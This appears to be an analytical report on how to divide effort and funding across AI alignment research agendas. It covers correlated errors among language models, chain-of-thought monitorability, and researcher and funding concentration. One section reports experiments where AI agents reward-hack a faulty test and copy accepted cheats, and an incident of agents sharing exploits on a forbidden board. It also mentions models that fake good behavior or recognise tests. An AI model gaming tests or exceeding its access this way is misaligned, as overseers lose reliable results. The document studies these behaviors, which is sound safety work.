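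Ron and colleagues found shared faults in programs written by different coding tools. Models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

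Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy, so using a different model as a judge did not remove bias.

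The same work includes a direct test of weak-to-strong training. Across 12 pairs of models, the stronger model gained more from its weaker supervisor when the two were more different. Part of the benefit seems to come from combining what each model knows. If leading models keep becoming more alike, weak-to-strong training may lose some of that benefit just as people need it for more capable systems.

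A larger panel doesn't necessarily help. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates were predicted to reach about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

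People's errors are correlated too, but less so on this task. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The comparison somewhat favors humans, because the majority opinion of 100 annotators was also used as the correct answer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar result in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

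Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All the models missed the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. No system of voting or choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems. With only 17 such problems, the true rate is uncertain, and a few errors in the answer key could account for much of the difference.

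*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that one interpretability method gave a more accurate check than reading models' answers, but not a more independent one. The study had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and compared their written answers with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Two models both accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time when judged by their answers and 9.1% when judged by probes. The rate fell because the probes were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

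Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but had little effect on how often both models accepted a false claim. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Lowering the correlation between two models' errors may not help much. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims, and at 0.26 both accept 8.2%. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but each model accepted only 17% of false claims, both would accept 8.0%, so a small gain in accuracy can help as much as a gain in independence.

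Developers can find some shared errors even when they don't know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if two models do this for the same pair, they must share that error. But the check doesn't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are consistent.

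These studies all measure ordinary errors on questions with known answers, and some of the models are now old. They don't measure how often two alignment techniques would miss the same dangerous behavior. But they make it unsafe to assume that models from different companies will provide independent checks, and the same problem would affect AI systems doing alignment research. A more direct test would apply several alignment techniques to the same set of deliberately flawed systems and record which flaws each technique missed, much as Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs on the same inputs.

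### A common shock to visible reasoning

Changes in how AI systems work can weaken several agendas at once. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so people and other AI systems can check it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended investing in monitoring this reasoning alongside existing safety methods, but warned that it might be fragile. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) gives evidence that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they will do.

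Losing readable reasoning would most affect research on monitoring a model's reasoning while it runs, using that reasoning in safety tests to find out why the model acted as it did, and rewarding good reasoning steps in training. It would also weaken safety arguments that rely on readable reasoning. Human feedback on final answers depends less on such reasoning, and interpretability may become more valuable because it examines a model's internal activity directly. A funder who had counted reasoning monitors, reasoning-based tests and training on reasoning steps as three separate bets would see all three lose value for the same reason.

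## What changes when agendas share researchers, funders and AI assistants?

Scientist AI and representation engineering share no failure mode in Dung and Mai's comparison. Work on both could still stall at once if they lost the same funder, competed for the same few researchers or relied on the same faulty AI assistant.

### A small field, unevenly divided

In 2025, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, roughly twice as many as in 2022, according to a count of known organizations. More than half of those organizations had five people or fewer. The count is rough, since it misses many academics who don't belong to a safety organization and lists one group twice. Staff numbers had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate the total would reach around 750 by late 2026.

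The earlier matches between agendas and hard problems came from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which also estimates how many full-time researchers most agendas have.

| Agenda | Estimated researchers |
|---|---|
| Adjusting trained models, including with human or AI feedback | More than 500 |
| Working out the exact computations inside a model | 100–200 |
| Filters and monitors around deployed models | More than 100 |
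| Steering a model's internal activity | 20–100 |
| Monitoring written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Getting safe work from AI that may be trying to cause harm | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong training | 2–20 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents and alignment) | 3 |

The top row alone comes close to the total of 600 because the two estimates count different people. Arb's figure includes company staff who tune commercial models, while the other count lists only 85 safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. The rows also can't be added up, because the same people can appear under several agendas, according to the review's *Methodology* page. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

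Even with these uncertainties, at least 50 times as many people work on feedback methods, which share many failure modes, as on Scientist AI, which shares few of them. But much of the feedback work is done because it improves products, so a safety funder couldn't simply reassign those people.

### Too few people

Moving ten people from feedback methods to Scientist AI would shrink the larger group by at most 2% and at least double the smaller one. The value of the move depends on whether those ten people could do the new work. Someone who has spent years tuning language models may know little of the probability theory that Scientist AI needs.

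In the earlier example of a field with 20 researchers, two teams of 10 did better than one team of 20. Now suppose that people who switch agendas are only half as productive in the new one. The second team of 10 then achieves what 5 specialists would, so its chance of success is 2% instead of 20%. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.98, or about 22%. The field would do better to keep all 20 people on the first agenda, which gives a 30% chance. The loss from switching shrinks as people learn, so a field loses less if it switches early.

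Newcomers have no old specialty to give up, but somebody has to train them. *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), a post by the London AI safety company Conjecture, describes established conceptual researchers as scarce. Conceptual researchers propose new ways of understanding the alignment problem. A newcomer who works alone gets almost no feedback, because most feedback comes from asking other researchers, and newcomers usually don't know any.

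Small agendas grow slowly even when money is available. If each researcher can train one newcomer every two years, and the newcomer can then train others, an agenda with 3 people needs six years to reach 24. A large agenda growing at the same rate would add hundreds of people in the first two years.

Very small teams may also be too small to benefit from increasing returns, though the size needed depends on the work. The three people on the learning-theoretic agenda still produced mathematical papers in 2025, but three people could hardly train and test a competitive AI system of a new kind.

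### People who think alike

As the field grows, it gains researchers, but they may still think alike. Conjecture argued that nearly all training for conceptual researchers relied on mentors who already had an approach. Newcomers absorb their mentors' assumptions along with their skills, and later find it hard to see the problem differently. The field's early bet on reinforcement learning suggests how much harm a widely shared assumption can do.

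Suppose the errors in any two researchers' estimates of an agenda's prospects had a correlation of 0.1. By the formula that Kohli applied to panels of AI judges, the average of 300 researchers' estimates would then be about as accurate as the average of 9.7 independent estimates. Doubling the number of researchers to 600 would raise the 9.7 only to 9.9. Nobody has measured this correlation among alignment researchers, but 0.1 is at the low end of the usual range for human forecasters.

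Shared training also makes it easier for people to check each other's results and join each other's projects quickly, which matters when researchers are scarce. A program can make its trainees less alike by choosing mentors who disagree, as MATS tries to do. But this only spreads newcomers among existing approaches, and if all the mentors share an assumption, their students probably will too.

### Recruiting for difference

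Refine was an attempt to produce researchers with new agendas of their own. It ran at Conjecture from August to October 2022, with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. The five participants spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and different views of the alignment problem, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting criticism and writing up the results. The program used a generalist mentor instead of specialists supervising work on their own topics, to avoid passing on one school's assumptions.

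Refine failed by its own standard. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the five participants had produced a radically different agenda. Two were pursuing ideas of their own that were fairly close to established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had moved into building up the field, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment. The participants did publish about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the program.

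The organizer blamed recruitment first. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups connected with effective altruism and the rationalist community, where many alignment researchers already met, so it was unlikely to reach linguists or sociologists. None of the participants was British or American, but coming from different countries did not give them very different ideas about alignment. PIBBSS, a fellowship that attracted a more varied group, also had trouble recruiting from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

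Five participants are too few to show that such programs can't work. If each had a 10% chance of founding a new agenda, all five would fail 59% of the time. Three months is also a short time to invent one. The organizer still ended the program, partly because training people to find new directions had come to seem like a way of leaving the hard questions to somebody else.

The organizers of AFFINE, a later seminar, relied heavily on participants teaching one another and asked them to look for new ways to frame the problem. *AFFINE a retrospective* appeared a month after the event, too soon to know whether the seminar would lead to a new agenda.

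AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 150 people, instead brought in a team that already had a different background, having worked on brain-computer interfaces (devices that connect the brain to a machine). The company's founders suspected that alignment researchers had learned little about cognitive science because their strengths were in mathematics and computer science. They reasoned that if the popular agendas were only the best of a narrow range, trying many neglected ones might turn up something better.

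The company listed ten neglected approaches. One was to copy the mechanisms that make people kind and cooperative, and others were to map human values from brain signals or use those signals to train AI. Arb Research reports that the effort has 15 full-time staff and lists three publications from the year to November 2025, none of which uses brain-computer interfaces. One concerns self-other overlap, a technique that makes a model represent itself and others more similarly so that it is less likely to deceive.

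AE Studio turned an idea from outside the field's usual background into a technique that others can test, which Refine had not managed in three months. AE Studio's advantages included a much larger staff and consulting profits to pay them. Those profits also make its research independent of the grantmakers who fund much of the rest of the field.

### Money from the same sources

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX showed how a funding shock can hit many agendas at once. In February 2022, the FTX Future Fund said it planned to give away at least $100 million that year, with AI safety among its priorities. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. The bankruptcy estate later recovered some of the money that charities had already received.

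Groups that had never taken FTX money were also affected. Open Philanthropy, the other very large funder, paused most new grants for work on the long-term future until January 2023 while it reconsidered its standards. The fall in technology shares had already shrunk the fortune that funded it. More groups were therefore competing for less money, and having an unusual technical approach didn't protect a group unless it also attracted a funder outside the usual ones.

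The field's full-time staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so the damage was not permanent. But a team that runs out of money for six months may break up, and a small agenda can then lose most of its expertise.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, remains a central funder. Arb Research names it as a funder of at least 18 agendas, in a review that Coefficient Giving also paid for. These include Scientist AI and the steering of models' internal activity, which is close to representation engineering. The review doesn't give amounts, so we can't tell how much each agenda would lose if Coefficient Giving withdrew. Scientist AI has five other named backers, including the Gates Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency. An agenda that tries to learn from the brain's social instincts has only one named backer, the Astera Institute.

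A field that relies on one central funder depends on that funder's judgment as well as its money. If the funder's staff wrongly dismiss an approach, the researchers working on it may have no other source of funding.

How a funder divides its money among teams also matters. Suppose four independent agendas have 10 researchers each, with the same chances of success as before. The chance that at least one succeeds is 59%. If one funder pays half the staff of every team and then collapses, four teams of 5 remain, and the chance falls to 8%. If the same funder had paid for two whole teams instead, the other two would remain, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be 36%. The gap is large because a team of 5 has only a 2% chance of success in this example. If it had a 10% chance, the two arrangements would leave almost the same chance of at least one success, 34% and 36%.

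Having several funders gives less protection if their money comes from the same industry. AI companies pay for most work on feedback methods and much interpretability research. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic. A slump in the value of AI companies could cut corporate research budgets and private donations at the same time. Government money is less exposed to that risk, but it depends on political priorities and can also be temporary. The UK AISI, for example, has doubts about running another program like the Alignment Project.

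### Research by the same AI systems

AI systems are starting to relieve the shortage of researchers. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. The estimate covers AI research in general, so the share for alignment research may differ. Still, if AI can lead this much research, a three-person agenda may soon run experiments that once needed a large team.

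AI assistants will probably help some agendas more than others. An AI system can try thousands of versions of a lie detector if a program can score each one, but no program can score whether researchers have defined deception correctly. Even in mathematical work, a computer can check that a theorem follows from its definitions but not that the definitions describe real AI systems. Interpretability experiments may therefore speed up more than attempts to work out what an aligned agent would be.

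Kitcher's model suggests that researchers could be wrong to move to the agendas where AI makes them most productive. Suppose 20 people split up between two agendas that can't both succeed. An agenda with *n* people succeeds with probability 0.4 × (1 − *e*^(−0.1*n*)). AI then makes each person five times as productive on the agenda whose work is easy to check, and doesn't help on the other.

| Easily checked agenda | Other agenda | AI help | Chance that one succeeds |
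|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 10 people | No | 51% |
| 10 people | 10 people | Yes | 65% |
| 16 people | 4 people | Yes | 53% |
| 6 people | 14 people | Yes | 68% |

The best response is to move people away from the agenda where AI helps, because a few people with AI can already do most of the useful work there. If researchers crowd into it instead, the field loses nearly all the benefit. The opposite holds when research is much slower. If productivity on both agendas is a tenth of its original level and AI still increases it fivefold on one, all 20 people should join the AI-assisted agenda, because it is still far from its limit.

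Agendas can also fail together in a new way when their researchers use the same AI system. The system might suggest hypotheses, write code and review results for teams that have never met. Different models share many errors, and copies of the same model are likely to share more.

The harm from sharing grows with the number of agendas. Suppose that an AI assistant has a 20% chance of containing a hidden flaw that ruins any research it supports, and that an agenda with a sound assistant has a 50% chance of success. With two agendas, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% if they use assistants with independent flaws and 60% if they use the same assistant. With ten agendas, the figures are 99% and 80%. Adding more agendas that use the same assistant can't raise the chance above 80%, because a flaw in that assistant would ruin them all.

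Flaws can also pass from one generation of AI to the next, and may build up over time, because later models train partly on text written by earlier ones. The agenda that addresses this develops ways for AI systems to supervise the improvement of other AI systems, and Arb Research estimates that only 1 to 10 people work on it.

### When AI agents copy each other's cheating

AI agents can also pick up bad methods from each other while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading AI models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and report the problem if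 they couldn't finish the task properly.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. When that code contained only honest work, 4% cheated. When it included an accepted cheat, 94% did.

Cheating also began without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this largely to a sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents who saw the sentence, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated when the sentence was missing and the record was empty.

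Catching a cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Labels seem to matter because agents treat acceptance as permission, but agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test.

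In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they warned others about the faulty test.

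Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. In one comparison, of the agents that were warned, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% did when the record marked it as accepted.

These results apply most directly to agents working together on one project. Teams studying debate and interpretability usually work on different problems, so one team's trick may be useless to the other. In the networks, all 3,055 agents given a second problem followed the rule. But when agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. A fresh agent working from the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% baseline. An agent that carries its whole working history from one agenda to another may therefore be riskier than one that starts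 fresh.

The setting was also unusually favorable to cheating. Every task was a programming problem that no honest solution could pass, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Alignment research has few tests with such a clear pass or fail, which could make cheating less tempting but also harder to notice. Cheating is likely to spread between agendas through a flawed safety benchmark that they share. If agents on one agenda find a way to score well without making a model safer, and agents on other agendas can read their code, several agendas could appear to succeed by exploiting the same flaw.

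Using different models might interrupt the spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did, so we can't assume that any one company's models will resist in every setting.

Something similar seems to have happened outside Vaid's experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test shared exploits on a message board they were not supposed to have. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that bad behavior spread through the group, but cautions that the strength of the effect is unclear. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually ready to copy what they found.

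Research groups could limit this spread by keeping their agents' code and records apart until someone has checked the work with hidden tests. But agents on different agendas would then repeat each other's work, which would use up some of the labor that AI had saved.

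## How should effort be divided, and when should it narrow?

Separate agendas repeat some of each other's work, so every extra agenda adds duplicated effort. A funder has to decide how much to give each one and when to stop supporting it. The following example uses invented numbers, but the reasoning would be the same with real ones.

### Splitting a budget between two agendas

Suppose there are two agendas, A and B, and only one needs to succeed. With the whole budget, A would succeed with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3. Each probability grows with the square root of the agenda's share of the budget, so an agenda with a quarter of the budget has half the chance it would have with all of it. If A gets a share *s* and B gets the rest, their chances of success are 0.5√*s* and 0.3√(1 − *s*).

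If the two successes exclude each other, the chance that one of them happens is the sum,

0.5√*s* + 0.3√(1 − *s*).

At the best split, a little more money would add the same amount to either chance. Setting the two slopes equal gives

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (0.5 / 0.3)² = 2.78.

A should therefore get about 74% of the budget and B about 26%. The chance of success is then 0.583, compared with 0.5 if A gets everything.

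If the agendas are independent, some of B's successes come when A has also succeeded, so B is worth less. The best split is then about 89% to A and 11% to B, which gives a 0.524 chance of success. If B succeeds only when A does, B adds nothing and A should get the whole budget.

| Split between A and B | Successes exclude each other | Independent | B succeeds only where A does |
|---|---|---|---|
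| 100–0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 89–11 | 0.571 | 0.524 | 0.472 |
| 74–26 | 0.583 | 0.517 | 0.430 |
| 50–50 | 0.566 | 0.491 | 0.354 |

A funder who doesn't know how the agendas are related could reasonably choose an 89–11 split, which is never more than 0.03 below the best result. Dividing the money equally is a poor default because it does worse than giving everything to A in two of the three cases.

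The best split also depends on how fast returns diminish. Suppose each approach's chance of success is proportional to its budget share raised to a power β, where β is below 1. When successes exclude each other, the ratio of A's share to B's is (0.5 / 0.3) raised to the power 1/(1 − β). A gets 66% of the budget if β is 0.25 and 89% if β is 0.75, where returns diminish more slowly. With constant or increasing returns, A should get everything in all three cases, so the argument for supporting B in this example depends entirely on diminishing returns.

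### A failure common to both

A single condition might make both agendas fail. For example, AI systems might learn early in training to fake good behavior. If such a condition has a probability of 0.4, the earlier figures hold only when it is absent, so we multiply them all by 0.6. The best chance of success falls from 0.583 to 0.350 if successes exclude each other, from 0.524 to 0.315 if the agendas are independent, and from 0.5 to 0.3 if B succeeds only where A does.

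Every value falls by 40%, but the best splits don't change, because the condition reduces success by the same proportion for every split. A funder who learns that two agendas share a failure mode has reason to be more pessimistic, but not to move money from one to the other.

The funder does have a reason to look for a third agenda. Suppose agenda C works only under the condition in which A and B both fail, and then has a 0.25 chance of success at full effort. That condition has probability 0.4, so C's overall chance at full effort is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, compared with 0.3 for A and 0.18 for B. If at most one agenda can succeed, the best shares are proportional to the squares of these chances. A gets 68%, B gets 24% and C gets 8%. Adding C raises the chance of success from 0.350 to 0.364.

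The gain is small because C is unlikely to succeed even where it is needed. The gain grows quickly if the shared failure becomes more likely. If the probability of that failure is 0.6 instead of 0.4, C should get 29% of the budget, and adding it raises the chance of success from 0.233 to 0.277.

### Shares too small for a team

On a square-root curve, 1% of the budget gives an agenda 10% of the chance of success it would have with the whole budget, so any agenda with any chance of success deserves some money. Real research doesn't work that way at very small budgets, because a team needs a minimum number of people to achieve anything.

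In a field of 50 people, C's 8% is four people. If four are too few to make progress, the field gains nothing from them on C and loses the work they could have done on A and B, so its chance of success falls to 0.336. It would do better to give C enough people to make progress or to leave it out. The table shows the best choices if every team needs a minimum number of people and the square-root curve holds above that minimum.

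| Smallest workable team | Best division with C (A, B, C) | Chance of success with C | Chance of success without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33, 12, 5 | 0.364 | 0.350 |
| 10 | 29, 11, 10 | 0.358 | 0.350 |
| 15 | 20, 15, 15 | 0.343 | 0.350 |

C is still worth supporting with a minimum of five or even ten, although it gets more than its ideal share. It is no longer worth supporting with a minimum of 15. A shortage of people with the right skills can have the same effect as a high minimum, since money for a team is useless if nobody can staff it.

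### Settling too early

A field can also redivide its effort as results come in. But early results can mislead, and once everyone has left an agenda, nobody produces the evidence that would bring them back.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this danger in two papers. In the version published in 2010, a group of scientists chooses between two methods whose success rates differ by only 0.001. The scientists start with random opinions about both methods. In each round, every scientist runs 1,000 trials using only the method they currently think is better, then updates their opinions using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. The simulation runs for 10,000 rounds.

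Early results depend heavily on luck. In 1,000 trials, chance alone typically moves the observed success rate by about 0.016, which is 16 times the real difference between the methods. If all the scientists see each other's results, one unlucky batch can lead the whole group to abandon the better method. If they form a ring and each sees only two neighbors' results, some don't see the unlucky batch and keep using the better method, and their later results can bring the others back to it. In simulations of an earlier version of the model with ten scientists, the group settled on the better method 89% of the time when everyone shared results and 97% of the time in a ring.

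The ring is slower, though. Zollman (2007) describes a trade-off between how reliably and how quickly a community reaches the right answer. The 2010 simulations also showed that stubborn scientists can protect the better method, because they need more evidence before they give it up. Disagreement had to last for a while and then stop to be useful, but groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often still disagreed when the simulation ended.

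Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In the early twentieth century, some doctors blamed stomach acid and others blamed bacteria. In 1954, a study of tissue from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the bacterial theory. But the study had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall received a Nobel Prize for showing that it is the main cause of ulcers.

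### How general is the result?

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the simulations with other parameter values in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and found that sharing less helps only when the problem is very hard. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the methods' success rates differed by 0.01, and vanished at a difference of 0.025. Larger batches of data also reduced the advantage.

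Larger groups did too. With 100 scientists and a difference of 0.001, the group found the better method 99.12% of the time when everyone shared results and 100% of the time in a ring. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20. If each round lasted a week, gaining the extra 0.88 percentage points would take almost 38 more years.

If the model lets scientists sometimes try the method they think is worse, groups that share everything can do better than groups that don't. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed several of Zollman's simplifying assumptions and concluded that the effect of communication depends heavily on context. Zollman now takes a similar view in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), reporting that a variety of approaches helps groups with difficult problems but hardly matters for easy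 ones, which individuals tend to solve anyway. Several laboratory experiments, in which people searched for good solutions while seeing some of each other's attempts, also found that limiting information can help.

Alignment looks more like a hard problem than an easy one, because many agendas have only a few researchers and their experiments seldom show clearly which agenda is better. Settling on the wrong agenda could also do more harm than it does in the simulations. The simulated methods are hard to tell apart because they are almost equally good, so a group that settles on the wrong one loses only one success in a thousand. Two alignment agendas might perform equally well in today's tests but differ enormously once AI systems are more capable than their supervisors, in which case settling too early could be disastrous.

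That doesn't make secrecy a good remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that limiting communication deprives scientists of data just when data are scarce. They prefer that researchers keep investigating methods that look less promising, and that fields set firm standards for how much evidence they need before dropping one. A funder may have to pay people to keep exploring, but can still let all the teams read each other's results.

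How many explorers a field needs is less clear. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists looking for important results among many possible approaches to a topic. Those who avoided approaches others had tried did far better than those who followed their colleagues, and in mixed groups they made the followers more productive. But *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* found that small changes in the rules the scientists follow can alter the results considerably. The model also concerns topics with many discoveries worth making, which Weisberg and Muldoon distinguish from races to a single answer. The model gives some support for keeping a few explorers, but not for any particular number.

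### When nobody knows the deadline

An agenda that finishes after powerful AI arrives may be useless, so a funder should multiply its chance of success by its chance of being ready in time.

Suppose a fast agenda needs 3 years and has a 30% chance of working, while a slow one needs 10 years and has a 50% chance. At most one of them can work, and the square-root curve applies as before. The funder thinks there is an 80% chance that powerful AI is more than 3 years away and a 40% chance that it is more than 10 years away. The fast agenda's chance of working in time is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the slow one's is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The best split gives 59% to the fast agenda and 41% to the slow one.

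If the funder became certain that powerful AI would arrive in 5 years, all the money should go to the fast agenda. If the funder became certain that it would take 20 years, 74% should go to the slow agenda. Learning the deadline can therefore justify concentrating the money, even when the funder has learned nothing new about the agendas.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work on the transition. In an August interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord agreed that work aimed at an early arrival has advantages, such as being more concrete and neglected, but still favored a balance. In the example, a funder who is unsure of the date should support both agendas, and one who thinks an early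 date is likely should lean toward the fast agenda without dropping the other.

Some work also has to start early or it won't get done. In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord argued that work done long before a danger arrives is more likely to aim at the wrong target, but that it is easier to set a field's direction early, and efforts to grow the field have longer to take effect. Some research also consists of many steps that must be done in order, so hiring more people later can't make up for a late start. A theory of how advanced AI systems form goals might require this kind of research, whereas a large set of similar experiments could begin late and still finish if enough people worked on it.

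Ord recommended putting more effort into direction and growth over the following decade. That decade has passed, so by the same reasoning, work on particular dangers should now get more weight. It also means that a funder who closes a slow theoretical agenda may be closing it permanently.

### Fitting a method into training

A method that works in research still has to fit the way developers build their systems. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai sort their techniques by how easily each one fits. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering all adjust a model that already has most of its abilities. This suits current practice, and developers can combine these techniques fairly easily.

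Debate and iterated amplification assume instead that a system acquires its abilities and its good behavior in the same process. Scientist AI departs further from current practice, since the long-term plan is to train new models from scratch. Dung and Mai think it will take a lot of experimental work to find out whether this can be combined with the usual process.

These difficulties should affect the budget long before anyone tries to combine methods. In the first example, where successes exclude each other, an even chance that developers could fit B's method into their training would cut B's chance of a useful success from 0.3 to 0.15. The best shares depend on the squares of the chances, so B's share would drop from 26% to 8%. The field's chance of success would fall from 0.583 to 0.522.

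A funder could respond by shrinking B, but paying engineers to solve the fitting problem might be better. If they were sure to succeed, their work would be worth up to a fifth of the whole budget. This kind of project is easy to overlook because it produces no new alignment method.

Combining methods also gets harder as their number grows. Two methods form one pair that could interact, four form six, and the seven techniques that Dung and Mai compare form 21. A field that can study seven methods may therefore be able to combine only two or three in the finished system. It also has to choose them early enough to fit them together. If powerful AI is five years away and fitting the methods together takes two, the field has to choose within three years, even if the evidence is still incomplete.

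### Keeping a method in reserve

The field can narrow without closing every other agenda, because a small team can keep a method usable in case conditions change. If 5 of the 50 people work on B as a reserve instead of on A, A's chance of success falls by 0.026, from 0.5 to 0.474.

In return, the field can wait longer before it has to switch. Suppose powerful AI is five years away and B needs three years of full effort. With a team already in place, the field can switch to B at any time in the next two years. If nobody works on B and a new team takes two years to train, the field would have to start training one today, before it knows whether A is failing.

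Economic theory suggests that reserves matter most when circumstances change quickly. *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* models people who learn from each other while the best choice keeps changing. In this model, if change is fast enough, groups with only close ties do little better in the long run than people choosing at random. The best arrangement is a large, closely connected group and several smaller communities that make different choices and exchange information with it slowly. In alignment, the large group might work on current language models while a few small teams study other designs.

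A reserve is useful only if the team keeps it up to date. A method last tested on models from three years ago may need so much repair that starting again would be as quick. The team should repeat its main experiments on new models and keep training newcomers. A folder of old papers and code would take less effort to maintain, but the field couldn't switch to it quickly.

### What evidence should trigger narrowing?

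As a rough rule, an agenda should close when its last few researchers would raise the overall chance of success more by working on the other agenda. Five people out of 50 give B about 32% of the chance of success it would have with all 50. If at most one agenda can succeed, those five add more on B than on A as long as B's chance at full effort is above 0.08, or about a sixth of A's. If the agendas are independent, B helps only when A fails, so it needs a chance of about 0.15, nearly a third of A's. If B can succeed only where A does, the five are better used on A, however high B's chance is.

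The funder therefore needs evidence about how likely B is to work *if A doesn't*. A good test result for A can provide this only if an unsafe method would probably have failed the same test. Suppose again that at most one of the two agendas can work, and that A passes a test that a working method passes 90% of the time.

| How often an unworkable method passes | Chance that A can work | Chance that B can work | Best split between A and B |
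|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.11 | 98–2 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.24 | 86–14 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 74–26 |

In the top row, B's chance is less than a sixth of A's, so the field should close B or leave it without a full team. In the middle row, the field should move some people to A but keep B going. In the bottom row, a broken method is as likely to pass the test as a working one, so a pass shouldn't change how effort is divided. When the danger is a system that behaves well because it recognizes the test, most alignment tests probably belong in the lower half of the table. Even a long run of good results on such tests is a weak reason to narrow.

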